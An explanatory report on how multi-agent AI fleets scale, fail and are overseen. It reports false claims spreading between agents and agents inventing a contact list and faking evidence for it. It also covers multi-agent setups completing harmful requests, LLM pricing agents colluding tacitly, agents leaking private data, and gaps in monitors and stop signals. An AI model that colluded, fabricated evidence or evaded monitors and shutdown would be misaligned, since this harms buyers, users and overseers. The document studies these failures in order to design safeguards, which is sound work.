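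With a small open model, accuracy on web research rose from 38.1% with one agent to 65.3% with sixteen. Claude-5-Sonnet found 10.6% of the contradictions planted in a large set of software manuals when it worked alone, and 57.5% in a group of eight. Four ScaleMAS agents fixed 80% of a set of software problems, using about half the tokens that eight agents working separately used to fix the same share. Qi and colleagues report that performance kept improving up to 128 agents.

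That is still far from 10,000, and a fleet of thousands may meet problems that small experiments rarely show. If each agent has a 1% chance of stalling during an hour, a team of five will probably have no stalls in that hour, while a fleet of 1,000 will average about ten. In a centralized fleet, a stalled worker holds up one task until somebody reassigns it, but a stalled orchestrator can stop everything below it. In ScaleMAS, a group with one failed agent did about as well as a group that had been one agent smaller from the start, because the failed agent's published work stayed in the store. An agent that keeps running and publishes plausible but false results would be harder to deal with, since other agents may cite its work and push it up the rankings.

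## Attacks, collusion and the ability to stop agents

An agent's work can get worse without a crash to alert anyone. *MeshHeal* (2026) tested networks of six agents in which some members became persistently unreliable. With AutoGen, a widely used framework for running groups of agents, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 42.4%. MeshHeal's own decentralized network stayed at about 84%, though it used more than three times as many tokens per task. Peers can evidently work around unreliable members without a planner.

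A compromised agent, one that an attacker has misled or taken over, is harder to deal with because its work may look good. Whoever protects a fleet has to keep such an agent from affecting the others, notice harm that shows up only across many agents, stop agents quickly, and find out afterwards what happened.

### How false claims spread

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked how a single false claim spread through groups of agents. In a star, every agent ended up stating the claim or relying on it. The share was 98% in a mesh, where agents message each other directly, and 92% in a layered group. It was lowest, at 82%, in a layered group whose agents could also message others on their own level.

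The claim spread more slowly in the mesh. Xie and colleagues modeled the chance that an agent adopts the claim in a given round as:

chance of adoption = 1 − (1 − β)^k

Here k is the number of agents that already hold the claim and send messages to this one, and β is the chance that any one of them passes it on. The best-fitting β was 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the mesh. But an agent in a mesh hears from more neighbors, and three that hold the claim have a combined 75% chance of convincing it. Agents rarely dropped the claim afterwards.

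Other agents can be less likely to adopt false claims. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, connected six copies of the model Grok 4.3 in a ring, where each agent had two neighbors, a denser network with four neighbors each, and a complete network with five. Agents that received a false claim adopted it a third of the time in all three networks, so the first agent convinced an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 others, respectively. When the exchange continued, the claim reached 20% of the other agents in the ring and 33% in each of the other two networks.

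Cutting links slows false claims, but it also leaves agents with fewer opinions to compare. Niu and colleagues express the risk as:

R = q × τ × d

A misled agent goes on to mislead R = qτd others on average, where q is the chance that a recipient adopts the claim, τ is the exposure per link and d is the number of links. A claim tends to die out when R is below 1. Suppose 32 agents are each right 65% of the time. Each needs 16 neighbors for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. If τ is 0.12 and q is one-third, R is 0.64 with 16 links and stays below 1 with up to 24. If q doubles, R is 1.28 even with 16 links, so no network can both reach 90% accuracy and keep R below 1. These numbers are only illustrative and assume that agents make independent mistakes, but they suggest that making agents more skeptical may help more than rearranging them.

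Extra links between agents also protect a group when a message goes missing. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), communication faults caused 96.5% to 97.2% of otherwise successful runs to fail in sequential and hierarchical groups, but only 36.8% to 61.6% in flat groups, where evidence could arrive by a second route. The second route made almost no difference when the fault occurred before the evidence reached that route.

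Agents can mislead each other without exchanging messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Claude created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The agents ran on models from different companies, so mixing models didn't prevent the mistake.

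A center can inspect every message and cut off a suspect agent. Xie and colleagues built software that traces where claims come from and intervenes when a false one starts to spread. It kept the false claim from taking hold in at least 89% of runs. The software works with any topology, so whoever runs it must be able to read the agents' messages but doesn't have to plan their work. Peers have firsthand evidence and other routes for information, which a worker that hears only from its orchestrator may lack. A marketplace can remove a dishonest seller from its listings, but it can't stop the seller's agent from dealing elsewhere.

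### When the user is the attacker

The person giving the orders can also be the attacker. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to single agents and to groups of agents. The table shows how often agents running on GPT-4o completed the harmful task.

| Task | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a browser | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
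| Writing code | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Using a desktop computer | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

In the browser tests, the star's specialists received only narrow instructions, while every agent in the mesh knew the overall goal and could refuse. The mesh was also the least useful, completing 81% of harmless browser tasks compared with the star's 97.6%. The star's problem came from its narrow specialists rather than its center. An orchestrator with a single worker completed only 5% of the harmful browser tasks, half as many as an agent working alone.

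Better safety training reduces these differences. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks, however Hagag and colleagues divided the roles. In the desktop tests, though, even strong models became somewhat more vulnerable when one agent delegated to another.

### Collusion without a conversation

Some harm doesn't show up in any single agent's record. Suppose two hotels' pricing agents each charge €120 a night, and each hotel earns €5,000 a week. If one agent cuts its price to €100, its hotel takes guests from the other and earns €6,500 that week. The rival agent then matches the cut, and both hotels earn €3,500 a week from then on. The first hotel has gained €1,500 once and loses €1,500 every week afterwards. Both agents can learn this by watching prices, so they may keep charging €120 without exchanging a message, which economists call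 tacit collusion.

Researchers have given language models a similar problem. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods under instructions to maximize long-run profit. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the researchers compared prices, mainly from the last 50 periods, with the competitive price and the monopoly price. At the competitive price, neither seller in a one-off contest could gain by changing its price alone. The monopoly price would maximize the sellers' combined profit. Small differences in the prompt's wording, such as whether it mentioned that undercutting a rival can increase sales, could change the outcome substantially.

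*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that, among newer models, pairs of GPT-5-mini agents that cared about future profit charged 57% more than the competitive price, and pairs using DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more. Short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents charged 29% less than the competitive price, which fits the hotel example, because an agent that ignores next week has good reason to cut its price now. Pairing a large model with a smaller one didn't prevent collusion, because the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed.

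The evidence on whether telling agents not to collude works is mixed. In the same study, this instruction brought the far-sighted agents' prices to 29% below the competitive level. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested a market in which sellers could divide products among themselves, and found that enforcing rules while the market ran reduced this division more than a written ban did. Even if a ban works, sellers who profit from high prices have little reason to include it in their agents' instructions.

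Agents can collude more when they can message each other, as sellers did in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025). But banning messages would not stop tacit collusion. Reid and colleagues cite research on German gasoline stations that adopted pricing algorithms that could not communicate with each other. In markets with two or three competitors, the stations' margins rose by about 36% after adoption.

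A marketplace operator is best placed to detect collusion because it has every seller's prices and bids. Reid and colleagues recommend looking for synchronized price changes and bids that reinforce each other. The operator would also need cost data, since two hotels may raise prices together because their energy bills went up. If the operator earned a commission on sales and did not want to investigate, buyers could look for collusion themselves by pooling the prices their agents receive. Replacing the market with an orchestrator would not necessarily help, because an orchestrator that set prices for both hotels could choose the monopoly price directly.

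### Safeguards for a group

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), makes a broader argument for safeguards that act on groups. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can perform the full range of tasks people can. Most safety research assumes that AGI will first appear as a single system, which its developer can test and train. Tomašev and colleagues think it may instead do so as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills.

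In one example, several agents produce a financial report. One finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyzes trends and an orchestrator combines the results. None of them could have produced the report alone. The most capable model is too expensive for many jobs, which encourages this kind of specialization, and protocols such as A2A make it easier for specialists to find each other. A group of agents could develop general ability gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. The change might go unnoticed at first, because tests of individual agents would not detect it.

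Single agents have since become more capable, which weakens the prediction. The paper describes agents that could complete software tasks of less than three hours, but agents in late 2026 often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's mathematics fleet showed how much a large group can achieve, but its agents ran on one company's model and had one owner, rather than being a patchwork of specialists that found each other in a market. But the case for group safeguards doesn't depend on the prediction, because colluding agents can already cause harm that testing each agent separately would miss.

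Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation that includes liability and insurance. The markets would be sandbox economies, with controlled connections to the outside world. Only some of the measures require anyone to observe activity across multiple agents.

| Measure | How it works | Does anyone need to see across agents? |
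|---|---|---|
| Market rules | Fees discourage harmful behavior, such as filling a shared database with duplicates | Partly, because the fee depends on what others have added |
| Identity | A registry links each agent's cryptographic key to a verified legal owner | Yes to run the registry, no to check one agent |
| Reputation | Agents that break trust lose access | Yes, to combine reports and detect fake ones |
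| Deposits | An agent loses its deposit if an overseer finds malice or negligence | No, only into the job concerned |
| Circuit breakers | Software slows or pauses agents when activity looks dangerous | Yes, except for limits on a single agent |
| Audit | Tamper-evident logs record actions and decisions | No to write a log, yes to trace harm through several agents |
| Agent standards | Each agent passes safety tests and runs in a restricted environment | No |

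Some of these measures depend on others. An agent with 50 identities can write itself 49 good reviews, so a reputation system needs a registry that shows when many agents have the same owner. Fixed limits are easy to game. If a circuit breaker pauses any agent that makes more than 100 trades a minute, a dishonest agent can make 99. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend changing the thresholds and keeping them secret, so participants have to trust whoever sets them.

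### Stopping agents

The owner of a centralized fleet can stop it by shutting down its machines or blocking its access to the model. Stopping only the orchestrator may not be enough, because the agents it started can keep running. In the earlier example of 1,000 workers under two layers of sub-planners, if one top-level sub-planner doesn't pass on a stop signal, the 110 agents below it keep running.

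Reid and colleagues suggest limits on how many sub-agents can run and for how long, as well as a shutdown signal that passes down the whole chain. A time limit works even when the signal fails, because an agent whose permission lasts ten minutes will stop unless somebody renews it. A large fleet can still do a lot in that time. OpenAI's mathematics agents averaged about 5,000 messages every ten minutes.

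When peers have many owners, nobody can stop the whole group at once, but each owner can shut down its own agents or refuse messages from a suspect without waiting for a central decision. Gossip could quickly spread a warning, or a false accusation, to the rest of the group. Peer networks can keep working after some members fail, which is normally a strength but also makes them harder to stop.

A marketplace can pause trading without controlling the agents' machines. Suppose an insurer cuts its price slightly and thousands of buyers' agents switch to it at once. When it raises its price to cope with the demand, they all switch to the next insurer, which does the same. A required delay between each decision and the resulting trade would slow this cycle. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that range from higher fees or rate limits for particular agents to a pause on all nonessential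 activity. Because a false alarm would also stop honest business, they want a safe way to resume work.

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to pause trading, but pausing one agent market doesn't stop agents from continuing elsewhere. Reid and colleagues conclude that in open environments, where agents have no common authority, no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared infrastructure. It is also unclear whether an operator that triggered a wider shutdown would have legal protection. Organizations that share a set of rules can agree in advance on who may pause activity, and can allow a cooling-off period before large transactions become final.

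### Finding out what happened

Investigators of a centralized fleet can work from one log that records every action in order. When agents belong to different organizations, each owner has only part of the record. Reid and colleagues suggest that participants share a system of agent identities and sign the records of their own agents' actions, so that investigators can combine the records. A signature shows who vouched for a record but doesn't prove that the record is accurate.

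Tomašev and colleagues recommend logs in which each entry contains a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry. Changing an old entry would alter every later hash. Someone who controlled the only copy of the log could still recompute the whole chain, but the new hashes would conflict with any that others had saved. Peers that keep independent records can therefore check each other, which a single central log doesn't allow. A marketplace's log shows who traded, when and at what price, but not why an agent chose its bid.

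Even a complete record may not identify a culprit. In the hotel example, neither agent needs to do anything more suspicious than leave its price unchanged. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that comes from many individually reasonable actions. Organizations may learn more by testing their agents together before deployment. They can introduce faults on purpose to see whether the group stops them from spreading, and they can share incident reports so that each doesn't have to discover the same problems alone. Reid and colleagues present these measures as options to weigh against the risk and cost of each deployment.

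### The risks of relying on a center

Centralized coordination gives attackers a single target. An attacker who takes over an orchestrator can direct all its workers, and one who takes over a registry can admit false agents or exclude honest ones. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or a group of agents, might capture the safeguards and turn them off or use them as weapons.

Workers also inherit the orchestrator's unintentional mistakes, although a layered design may reduce this problem. In *ResMAS* (2026), a hierarchy withstood agents' errors better than a simple centralized group with the same prompts. This is consistent with the somewhat lower spread that Xie and colleagues measured in layered groups.

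Monitors also miss things. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Using a second model as a monitor helps less if it has the same blind spots as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

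Human reviewers have different weaknesses. They tend to trust automated results too much, and may start approving by reflex after many requests. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known failures among the items they review and counting how many they catch. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent overseers with the power to investigate and intervene. That would make a fleet less dependent on any one monitor, but each overseer would need access to the agents' records.

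## How much each method reveals, and to whom

An overseer with access to agents' records also learns about the agents' principals. So do orchestrators, marketplaces and other agents, through their ordinary work. Two measures help compare how much each method reveals. The first is the total number of disclosures, counting one each time a party learns a fact it didn't already have about an agent or its principal. The second is the largest share of all the facts that any one party holds, including facts about itself.

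### Counting disclosures

Suppose n agents each have one fact to report, such as a budget. In a star network, every agent tells the coordinator, which makes n disclosures. In a full broadcast, every agent tells every other agent, which makes n(n − 1) disclosures. Agents can also deal in separate pairs, each telling only its partner.

| Pattern | Disclosures, 4 agents | Largest share | Disclosures, 1,000 agents | Largest share |
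|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 4 | 100% | 1,000 | 100% |
| Full broadcast | 12 | 100% | 999,000 | 100% |
| Separate pairs | 4 | 50% | 1,000 | 0.2% |

A star and a broadcast have the same largest share of facts held by any one party, but in a star only the coordinator holds every fact, while in a broadcast every agent does. Gossip takes fewer messages than a direct broadcast but still results in 999,000 disclosures, because every agent ends up with every fact.

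The number of disclosures can also rise while the largest share of facts held by any one agent falls. If each of 1,000 agents exchanges facts with five others, there are 5,000 disclosures, five times as many as in a star, but no agent holds more than 0.6% of the facts. If a traveler's agent asks 50 hotels directly, 50 companies learn when the traveler will be away from home. A booking site would share the traveler's plans with fewer companies, but the site would know every customer's plans.

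The largest share depends heavily on who counts as a party. Suppose 1,000 agents deal in random pairs, and one cloud company hosts 600 of them and can read what they read. The company sees a fact if it hosts either agent in the pair, so it sees about 84% of all facts (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), although no agent holds more than 0.2%. Layers of planners can produce a similar gap, because the root planner reads only summaries while the fleet's owner can log everything.

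Both measures are crude because they give a medical diagnosis the same weight as a breakfast order and treat each fact as either known or unknown. A coordinator can learn that a budget is above 7 credits without learning the exact amount, and that partial knowledge is enough for many decisions.

### What a coordinator needs to know

Haupt and Hitzig (2021), in *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, ask when a coordinator can avoid learning more than it needs. Their coordinator asks one agent at a time a yes-or-no question and rules out possibilities until it can determine the outcome. The procedure is contextually private if the coordinator learns only what it needs to determine that outcome.

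The test compares two possible facts about one agent while holding everyone else's information fixed. If the coordinator can tell at the end which one is true, even though both facts would lead to the same outcome, the agent has revealed information unnecessarily.

In symbols, θᵢ is agent i's private information, θ₋ᵢ is everyone else's, and φ is the rule that turns all of it into an outcome. The procedure is contextually private if

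φ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≠ φ(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ)

whenever the answers let the coordinator distinguish θᵢ from θᵢ′ while θ₋ᵢ stays the same. In an auction, the outcome includes both who wins and what each bidder pays.

Serial dictatorship meets this standard. Agents choose in a fixed order from whatever is left. If four agents choose among four time slots on a shared machine, the coordinator learns the first agent's favorite slot but not how it ranks the other three. The coordinator learns nothing about the last agent's preferences, because that agent takes the remaining slot. But the order doesn't depend on how much each agent needs a slot, so an agent with a trivial job may take one that another agent needs urgently.

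A descending auction, which is one way to run a first-price auction, is also contextually private. The price starts high and falls until an agent accepts and pays it. The coordinator needs the winner's exact bid to set the payment, and it never asks the losers about lower prices. Haupt and Hitzig prove that, among efficient auctions in which only the winner pays and the payment depends on a bid's rank, only the first-price rule can be contextually private when the coordinator questions agents one at a time.

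In a second-price auction with three or more bidders, the coordinator can't always avoid learning more than it needs to determine the outcome. Suppose it knows that agent A bids 9, and that B and C each bid either 4 or 7. The price is 7 if at least one of them bids 7. The coordinator asks B, who bids 4, and then has to ask C, who bids 7. The price would have been 7 whatever B bid, so B's answer was unnecessary. If the coordinator asks C first, C faces the same risk.

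The same problem arises when two agents might swap time slots, which should happen only if both want to. If one agent admits that it wants to swap and the other refuses, the first has weakened its position for nothing. Stable matching has a similar problem. It assigns students to schools so that no student prefers a school where they would have priority over someone it admitted. When students' scores and preferences are private, a change in one student's information sometimes affects the assignment only if another student's information changes too. The coordinator has to question one of them first, and may learn something that doesn't affect the assignment.

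### Four ways to allocate one hour of computing

In the earlier auction example, A, B, C and D bid 9, 7, 4 and 2 credits for an hour of computing. What the coordinator knows at the end depends on the procedure.

If the agents report everything to a planner, the planner learns all four figures and any reasons given with them, such as a deadline or a client's cash problems. The reports may not be accurate, because agents with competing interests may exaggerate if there is no penalty for it.

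In a sealed second-price auction, the coordinator sees the same four figures, each with a name attached. A wins and pays 7. The coordinator did not need to know that C bid 4 and D bid 2, or that A would have paid up to 9.

In a descending auction that starts at 10 credits and falls by one credit at a time, nobody accepts 10 and A accepts 9. The auction stops there, and the coordinator learns A's bid and that nobody else bid more than 9.

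Under the last procedure, the coordinator asks the whole group whether exactly one bid is above a given price, and gets back only yes or no. It starts at 1 credit and works upward. From 1 to 6 the answer is no, because both A and B have bid more. At 7 the answer is yes, so the coordinator sets the price at 7 and asks who bid more, and A answers. The result is the same as in the sealed second-price auction.

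| Procedure | What the coordinator knows at the end | Exact bids it can link to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting everything to a planner | A stated 9, B 7, C 4 and D 2, plus any reasons they gave | 4 of 4 |
| Sealed second-price auction | A bid 9, B 7, C 4 and D 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Descending auction | A bid 9, and nobody else bid more than 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Count questions | A bid more than 7, at least one other agent bid exactly 7, and nobody else bid more than 7 | 0 of 4 |

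A coordinator at the center of a star network may hold only some of the facts, depending on what it asks and when it stops asking.

Count questions require a way to combine answers without showing who gave them. Haupt and Hitzig describe a version with paper envelopes. For each possible price, every bidder anonymously submits a sealed envelope containing a yes or a no. The coordinator opens all the envelopes for the lowest price, then the next, until it reaches a price with exactly one yes, and returns the rest unopened. This reveals slightly more than a single yes or no answer from the group, because the coordinator can count the yeses at each price it opens. In the example, it would learn that somebody bid 2 and somebody bid 4, but not who. The procedure also fails if the top two bids are equal, because there is then no price that exactly one bidder exceeds. Cryptography can hide the bids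 more completely, but it requires more computation.

A double auction between many buyers and sellers can also be contextually private if it uses count questions and the two middle values differ. Stable matching generally requires more complicated questions, about several groups of students at once.

The descending auction protects the losers' privacy better than the winner's. As in any first-price auction, agents bid less than the hour is worth to them. In Haupt and Hitzig's example of two bidders whose values are spread evenly over a range, each bids half its value. With four such bidders, each would bid three-quarters of its value, so a coordinator that knows how agents calculate their bids could infer from A's bid of 9 that the hour is worth 12 credits to A. Descending auctions can also take many messages. If the price had started at 100, the coordinator would have collected 364 refusals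 before A accepted, whereas sealed bids take four messages.

Contextual privacy has limits as a standard. It covers only what the coordinator learns, not what bidders learn from each other or from a published price, and it doesn't restrict what the coordinator does with information it needed. A coordinator can also meet the standard trivially by choosing a rule that makes everything relevant. Haupt and Hitzig point out that if every possible combination of bids leads to a different payment, any procedure that carries out the rule is contextually private, even one that collects every bid. The standard is therefore useful for comparing ways to carry out a sensible rule, but not for judging whether the rule is sensible.

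### What honest bids can cost the bidders

A second-price auction rewards truthful bids, so it gives the coordinator an accurate record of what the item was worth to every losing bidder. A planner may lack this information.

Suppose another hour of computing is auctioned a week later and A isn't interested. B should win with a bid of 7 and pay C's bid of 4. But the coordinator has a record of B's earlier bid of 7, so it sets a minimum price of 6.90 just for B, who pays 2.90 more than it otherwise would. If B had expected this, it would have bid less than 7 in the first auction. The usual argument for truthful bidding covers a single auction, and it applies to repeated auctions only if bidders can rely on the coordinator not to use their old bids.

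Texas and other states have accused Google of doing something like this on AdX, the exchange where advertisers bid for space on web pages. A 2022 complaint, which Haupt and Hitzig quote, alleges that Google induced advertisers to bid their true value and then secretly used their past bids to create "unique and custom per-buyer floors," or minimum prices.

The allegation has not gone to trial. Judge Sean Jordan refused to dismiss the states' lawsuit in January 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Google Loses Bid to Dismiss Texas’ Ad Market Antitrust Suit*, 2025). That June, he allowed a jury to hear antitrust claims from a dozen states and deceptive trade practice claims from 15 states (Bloomberg Law, *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims*, 2025). The trial was due to begin in August, but in July Jordan postponed it until a federal case against Google in Virginia reached a final judgment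 (Scarcella, *US judge delays Texas antitrust trial over Google digital ads*).

The Virginia court had already found that Google held an illegal monopoly in advertising technology. In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make Google sell AdX and gave the two sides 30 days to draft a final judgment (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). In early October they still disagreed about the wording. The Justice Department wanted Google to open the exchange to rivals within six months, and Google wanted twelve (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). The Texas trial was therefore still on hold.

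Brinkema's remedies are meant to restore competition, but they could also increase the number of disclosures. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), Google will have to give competitors in the ad auctions real-time data from AdX and its system for publishers. Google will keep its own copy, so more companies will have the data.

If the Texas allegation is true, a different procedure could have prevented the practice. Haupt and Hitzig suggest letting advertisers bid anonymously and reveal their identity only if they win. Google could still have learned that someone had bid 7 and raised the floor for everyone, but it could not have singled out B. A descending auction would not have collected the losing bids.

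### Agents that volunteer information

These comparisons assume that an agent only answers the question, but language models often say a good deal more. An agent asked whether it will pay 8 credits might reply that it can't because its client is short of cash until Friday. A form that accepts only yes or no would prevent this, but many agents coordinate in ordinary sentences.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much agents overshare. It used 1,000 scenarios, split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In a typical one, an agent has to book a follow-up appointment for a patient. Each scenario includes a file of sensitive details, usually about 29, and the task requires about three of them. Two experts in the relevant field judged which details were necessary. An unnecessary detail counts as a leak if it appears somewhere it shouldn't,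 even if nobody outside the system sees it.

Five models attempted each scenario, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker, which produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. Software searched the records for planted markers and for formats such as Social Security numbers, and a language model looked for paraphrases, which accounted for 82% of the leaks. An agent might write that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" without copying the diagnosis code, and a filter that looks for codes would miss it.

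| Where the leak appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory shared by the two agents | 46.7% |

Adding a worker agent reduced leaks in the final output. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that this may be because the coordinator got more structured instructions, not because coordination protects privacy. The extra agent also created messages and shared memory that a single agent doesn't have. In 41.7% of runs, a message or the shared memory contained a leak while the final output was clean. These were about 60% of the runs with any leak, so an auditor who checked only final outputs would miss most of the runs that leaked.

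Delegation could reduce what each agent knows. The coordinator has all 29 details, but it could give the worker only the three that the job requires, or about 10%. These models usually sent more. In one healthcare system examined by El Yagoubi and colleagues, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then returned an appointment confirmation that contained nothing objectionable.

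Leak rates varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in its messages in 28.1% of runs and in its final outputs in 3.3%, compared with 96.2% and 47.5% for Mistral Large. GPT-4o leaked far less often in its outputs (17.2%) than in its messages (76.8%), which suggests that its training mainly discouraged leaks to users. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may leak less.

The rate in messages was 69.3% in scenarios without an attack and 66.3% in those with the strongest attacks, so attackers weren't the main cause. A smaller test of four popular frameworks, also without attacks, found rates of only 28% to 35%. The 69.3% figure contradicts El Yagoubi and colleagues' explanation that attacks caused the gap between this test and the overall 68.8%. Differences in the scenarios or the software seem a more likely cause, so the ranking of messages above outputs is more reliable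 than the exact percentages.

When one principal owns both agents, an overlong message between them may do no immediate harm, but it leaves another copy of the information for an attacker, a careless employee or a hosting company to find. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents also sent unnecessary details to tools outside the fleet in 62% to 86% of cases.

It is not known whether topology changes these rates, because every team in the main tests had one coordinator and one worker. Larger groups have more links that could leak. If each link independently leaked in 68.8% of runs, a star with three workers would leak somewhere in 97% of runs, and a mesh of four agents in 99.9%. Real links are probably not independent, but at anything near this rate, almost every large group would leak something, whatever its topology.

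Topology has a clearer effect on who receives each leak. An unnecessary detail reaches one agent if an orchestrator sends it to a single worker, but if an agent posts it on a message board shared by ten agents, it reaches the other nine. When peers have different owners, even a single recipient may be a competitor or the other side in a negotiation, and no common owner can order it to delete the message.

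Telling agents to protect privacy did little to reduce leaks in their messages. In a separate set of scenarios without attacks, such an instruction cut leaks in final outputs from 48% to 19%, but only from 31% to 29% in messages and shared memory. A filter that removed details the receiving agent didn't need worked much better on those internal channels. In 120 scenarios, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the lost tasks required the agents to share the information.

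A filter has to read every message it removes unnecessary details from. This access adds little to what the owner can already see if one owner runs the whole fleet. Between agents with different owners, a shared filter would hold 100% of the facts, like the coordinator in a star network. Each owner could instead filter its own agents' outgoing messages, so that unnecessary details never reached anyone else.

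## How agent monitoring becomes surveillance of people

Filtering an agent's outgoing messages protects its principal from other agents, but not from the agent's own deployer, which can read the unfiltered messages. Many proposals for making agents safer would have deployers and others collect more of this information, and sometimes keep it for years. Chan and colleagues assess three such measures.

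| Measure | What it collects | Who holds or sees it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A mark showing that an agent is involved, and sometimes which one and whose | The deployer attaches it, and a bank, website, regulator or other agent may see it | Showing people that they are dealing with an agent, and tracing its actions to those responsible |
| Real-time monitoring | Inputs, outputs and tool requests as they happen | The deployer, and tool providers for the requests they receive | Stopping harmful actions early |
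| Activity log | A stored record of inputs, outputs and tool use | The deployer and tool providers | Investigating incidents and finding harm that develops slowly |

An identifier can be as simple as an extra line in a request to a website. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an "agent card" to it, which could hold much more than the A2A cards of the same name. The card might list the user's identity, the goals the user has set, the tools the agent can use and other people it has dealt with. If somebody reports a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on the transactions to a card and ask the deployer to shut the agent down. But anyone who can read the card also learns who the user is and what they want.

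Real-time monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on certain tools. The deployer can flag an action and pause the agent until the user confirms it, as banks hold suspicious payments.

Live monitoring can't catch some harms because they take too long to appear. A company might discover only after a year that its hiring agent had been rejecting good applicants unfairly. Investigators would then need old logs, and might have to combine the logs of several agents if one had taken over from another. Those logs would also be a long-term record of everyone who had applied.

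Chan and colleagues' main warning is that if agents replace people in many activities, information about the agents "might be tantamount to information about the users". Somebody who phones a clinic, compares loans and writes to a divorce lawyer leaves a partial record in each place. If an agent does all three, its deployer can record all of it in one log, often with the user's reasons, because the user had to explain them to the agent. This makes agents easier to monitor than people, and Chan and colleagues worry that governments or deployers will abuse that.

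### Microsoft Agent 365

Employers can already buy software that combines all three measures. Microsoft released Agent 365 for general commercial use on May 1, 2026. It is a control plane, which is software that lets an administrator list, monitor, permit and block all the agents in an organization. Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance* lists a price of $15 a month for each person who manages agents or has them do work.

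The core of Agent 365 is a registry. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) explains that each entry can include an agent's owner, permissions, data access, tools and usage, though the detail varies with the agent's platform. Administrators can see how many people use an agent and how often, connect its activity with particular users, and export the data. Agent 365 can also ensure that each agent identity has a sponsor, an employee responsible for its access. Sponsors make it easier to hold somebody accountable, but they also link the agent's record to a named person.

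The registry extends beyond Microsoft's own products. In May, Microsoft began previewing a feature that imports the agents an organization runs on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Another preview searches employees' Windows machines for OpenClaw, an agent that people install themselves. A page called "Shadow AI" lists the machines where OpenClaw is running, and administrators can block the common ways of running it. Microsoft said it would add other local agents, including Claude Code.

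Security staff can also watch what agents do. Network controls that were available from the start can limit which websites agents contact and filter the files they transfer. Microsoft announced a preview for June 2026 that would link each local agent to its device, the identities it uses and the cloud resources those identities can reach. Investigators could then examine the agent's file access and network activity, and the software could block a coding agent while it was running. These measures are reasonable, since an agent with an employee's permissions can send a confidential file to the wrong person in seconds.

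Agent 365's documentation also describes other features for reviewing employees' conversations with agents. Administrators can set policies that search these conversations for unethical or inappropriate behavior and send any matches for review. Legal staff can search the conversations across all agents, preserve them for a lawsuit, and see which documents an agent opened while it worked.

An administrator could infer much more than this from the records. Suppose an employee's agent opens the parental leave policy on Monday, compares health plans on Tuesday and moves several morning meetings on Thursday. No record mentions a pregnancy, but an administrator may suspect one. If another employee's agent looks up notice periods and collects old performance reviews, the employee may be about to resign. Neither of Microsoft's May announcements describes drawing such conclusions about employees.

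Many of the conclusions drawn about people from agent activity would be wrong. If 20 of a company's 1,000 employees plan to leave, and a certain pattern of agent activity appears for 80% of them and 5% of everyone else, the pattern picks out 16 people who plan to leave and 49 who don't. About three-quarters of the people it picks out would be wrongly suspected. A manager who quietly passes over all 65 for promotion may never learn that most of them had no plans to leave.

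### Watching decentralized agents

People can avoid a deployer by downloading a model and running their own agent. But the agent still needs a machine to run on, and it has to use websites, banks and other services. Chan and colleagues describe how the companies that provide the machine and the services could monitor the agent.

A cloud provider can notice a large fleet of agents because it uses so much computing power, and could ask the customer for proof that the agents have identifiers or are monitored. This wouldn't affect somebody with a single agent. But to find out whether a large customer is running agents, the provider may have to examine what its machines are doing, which could reveal sensitive facts about users. Since a handful of companies dominate cloud computing, Chan and colleagues say that monitoring all their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

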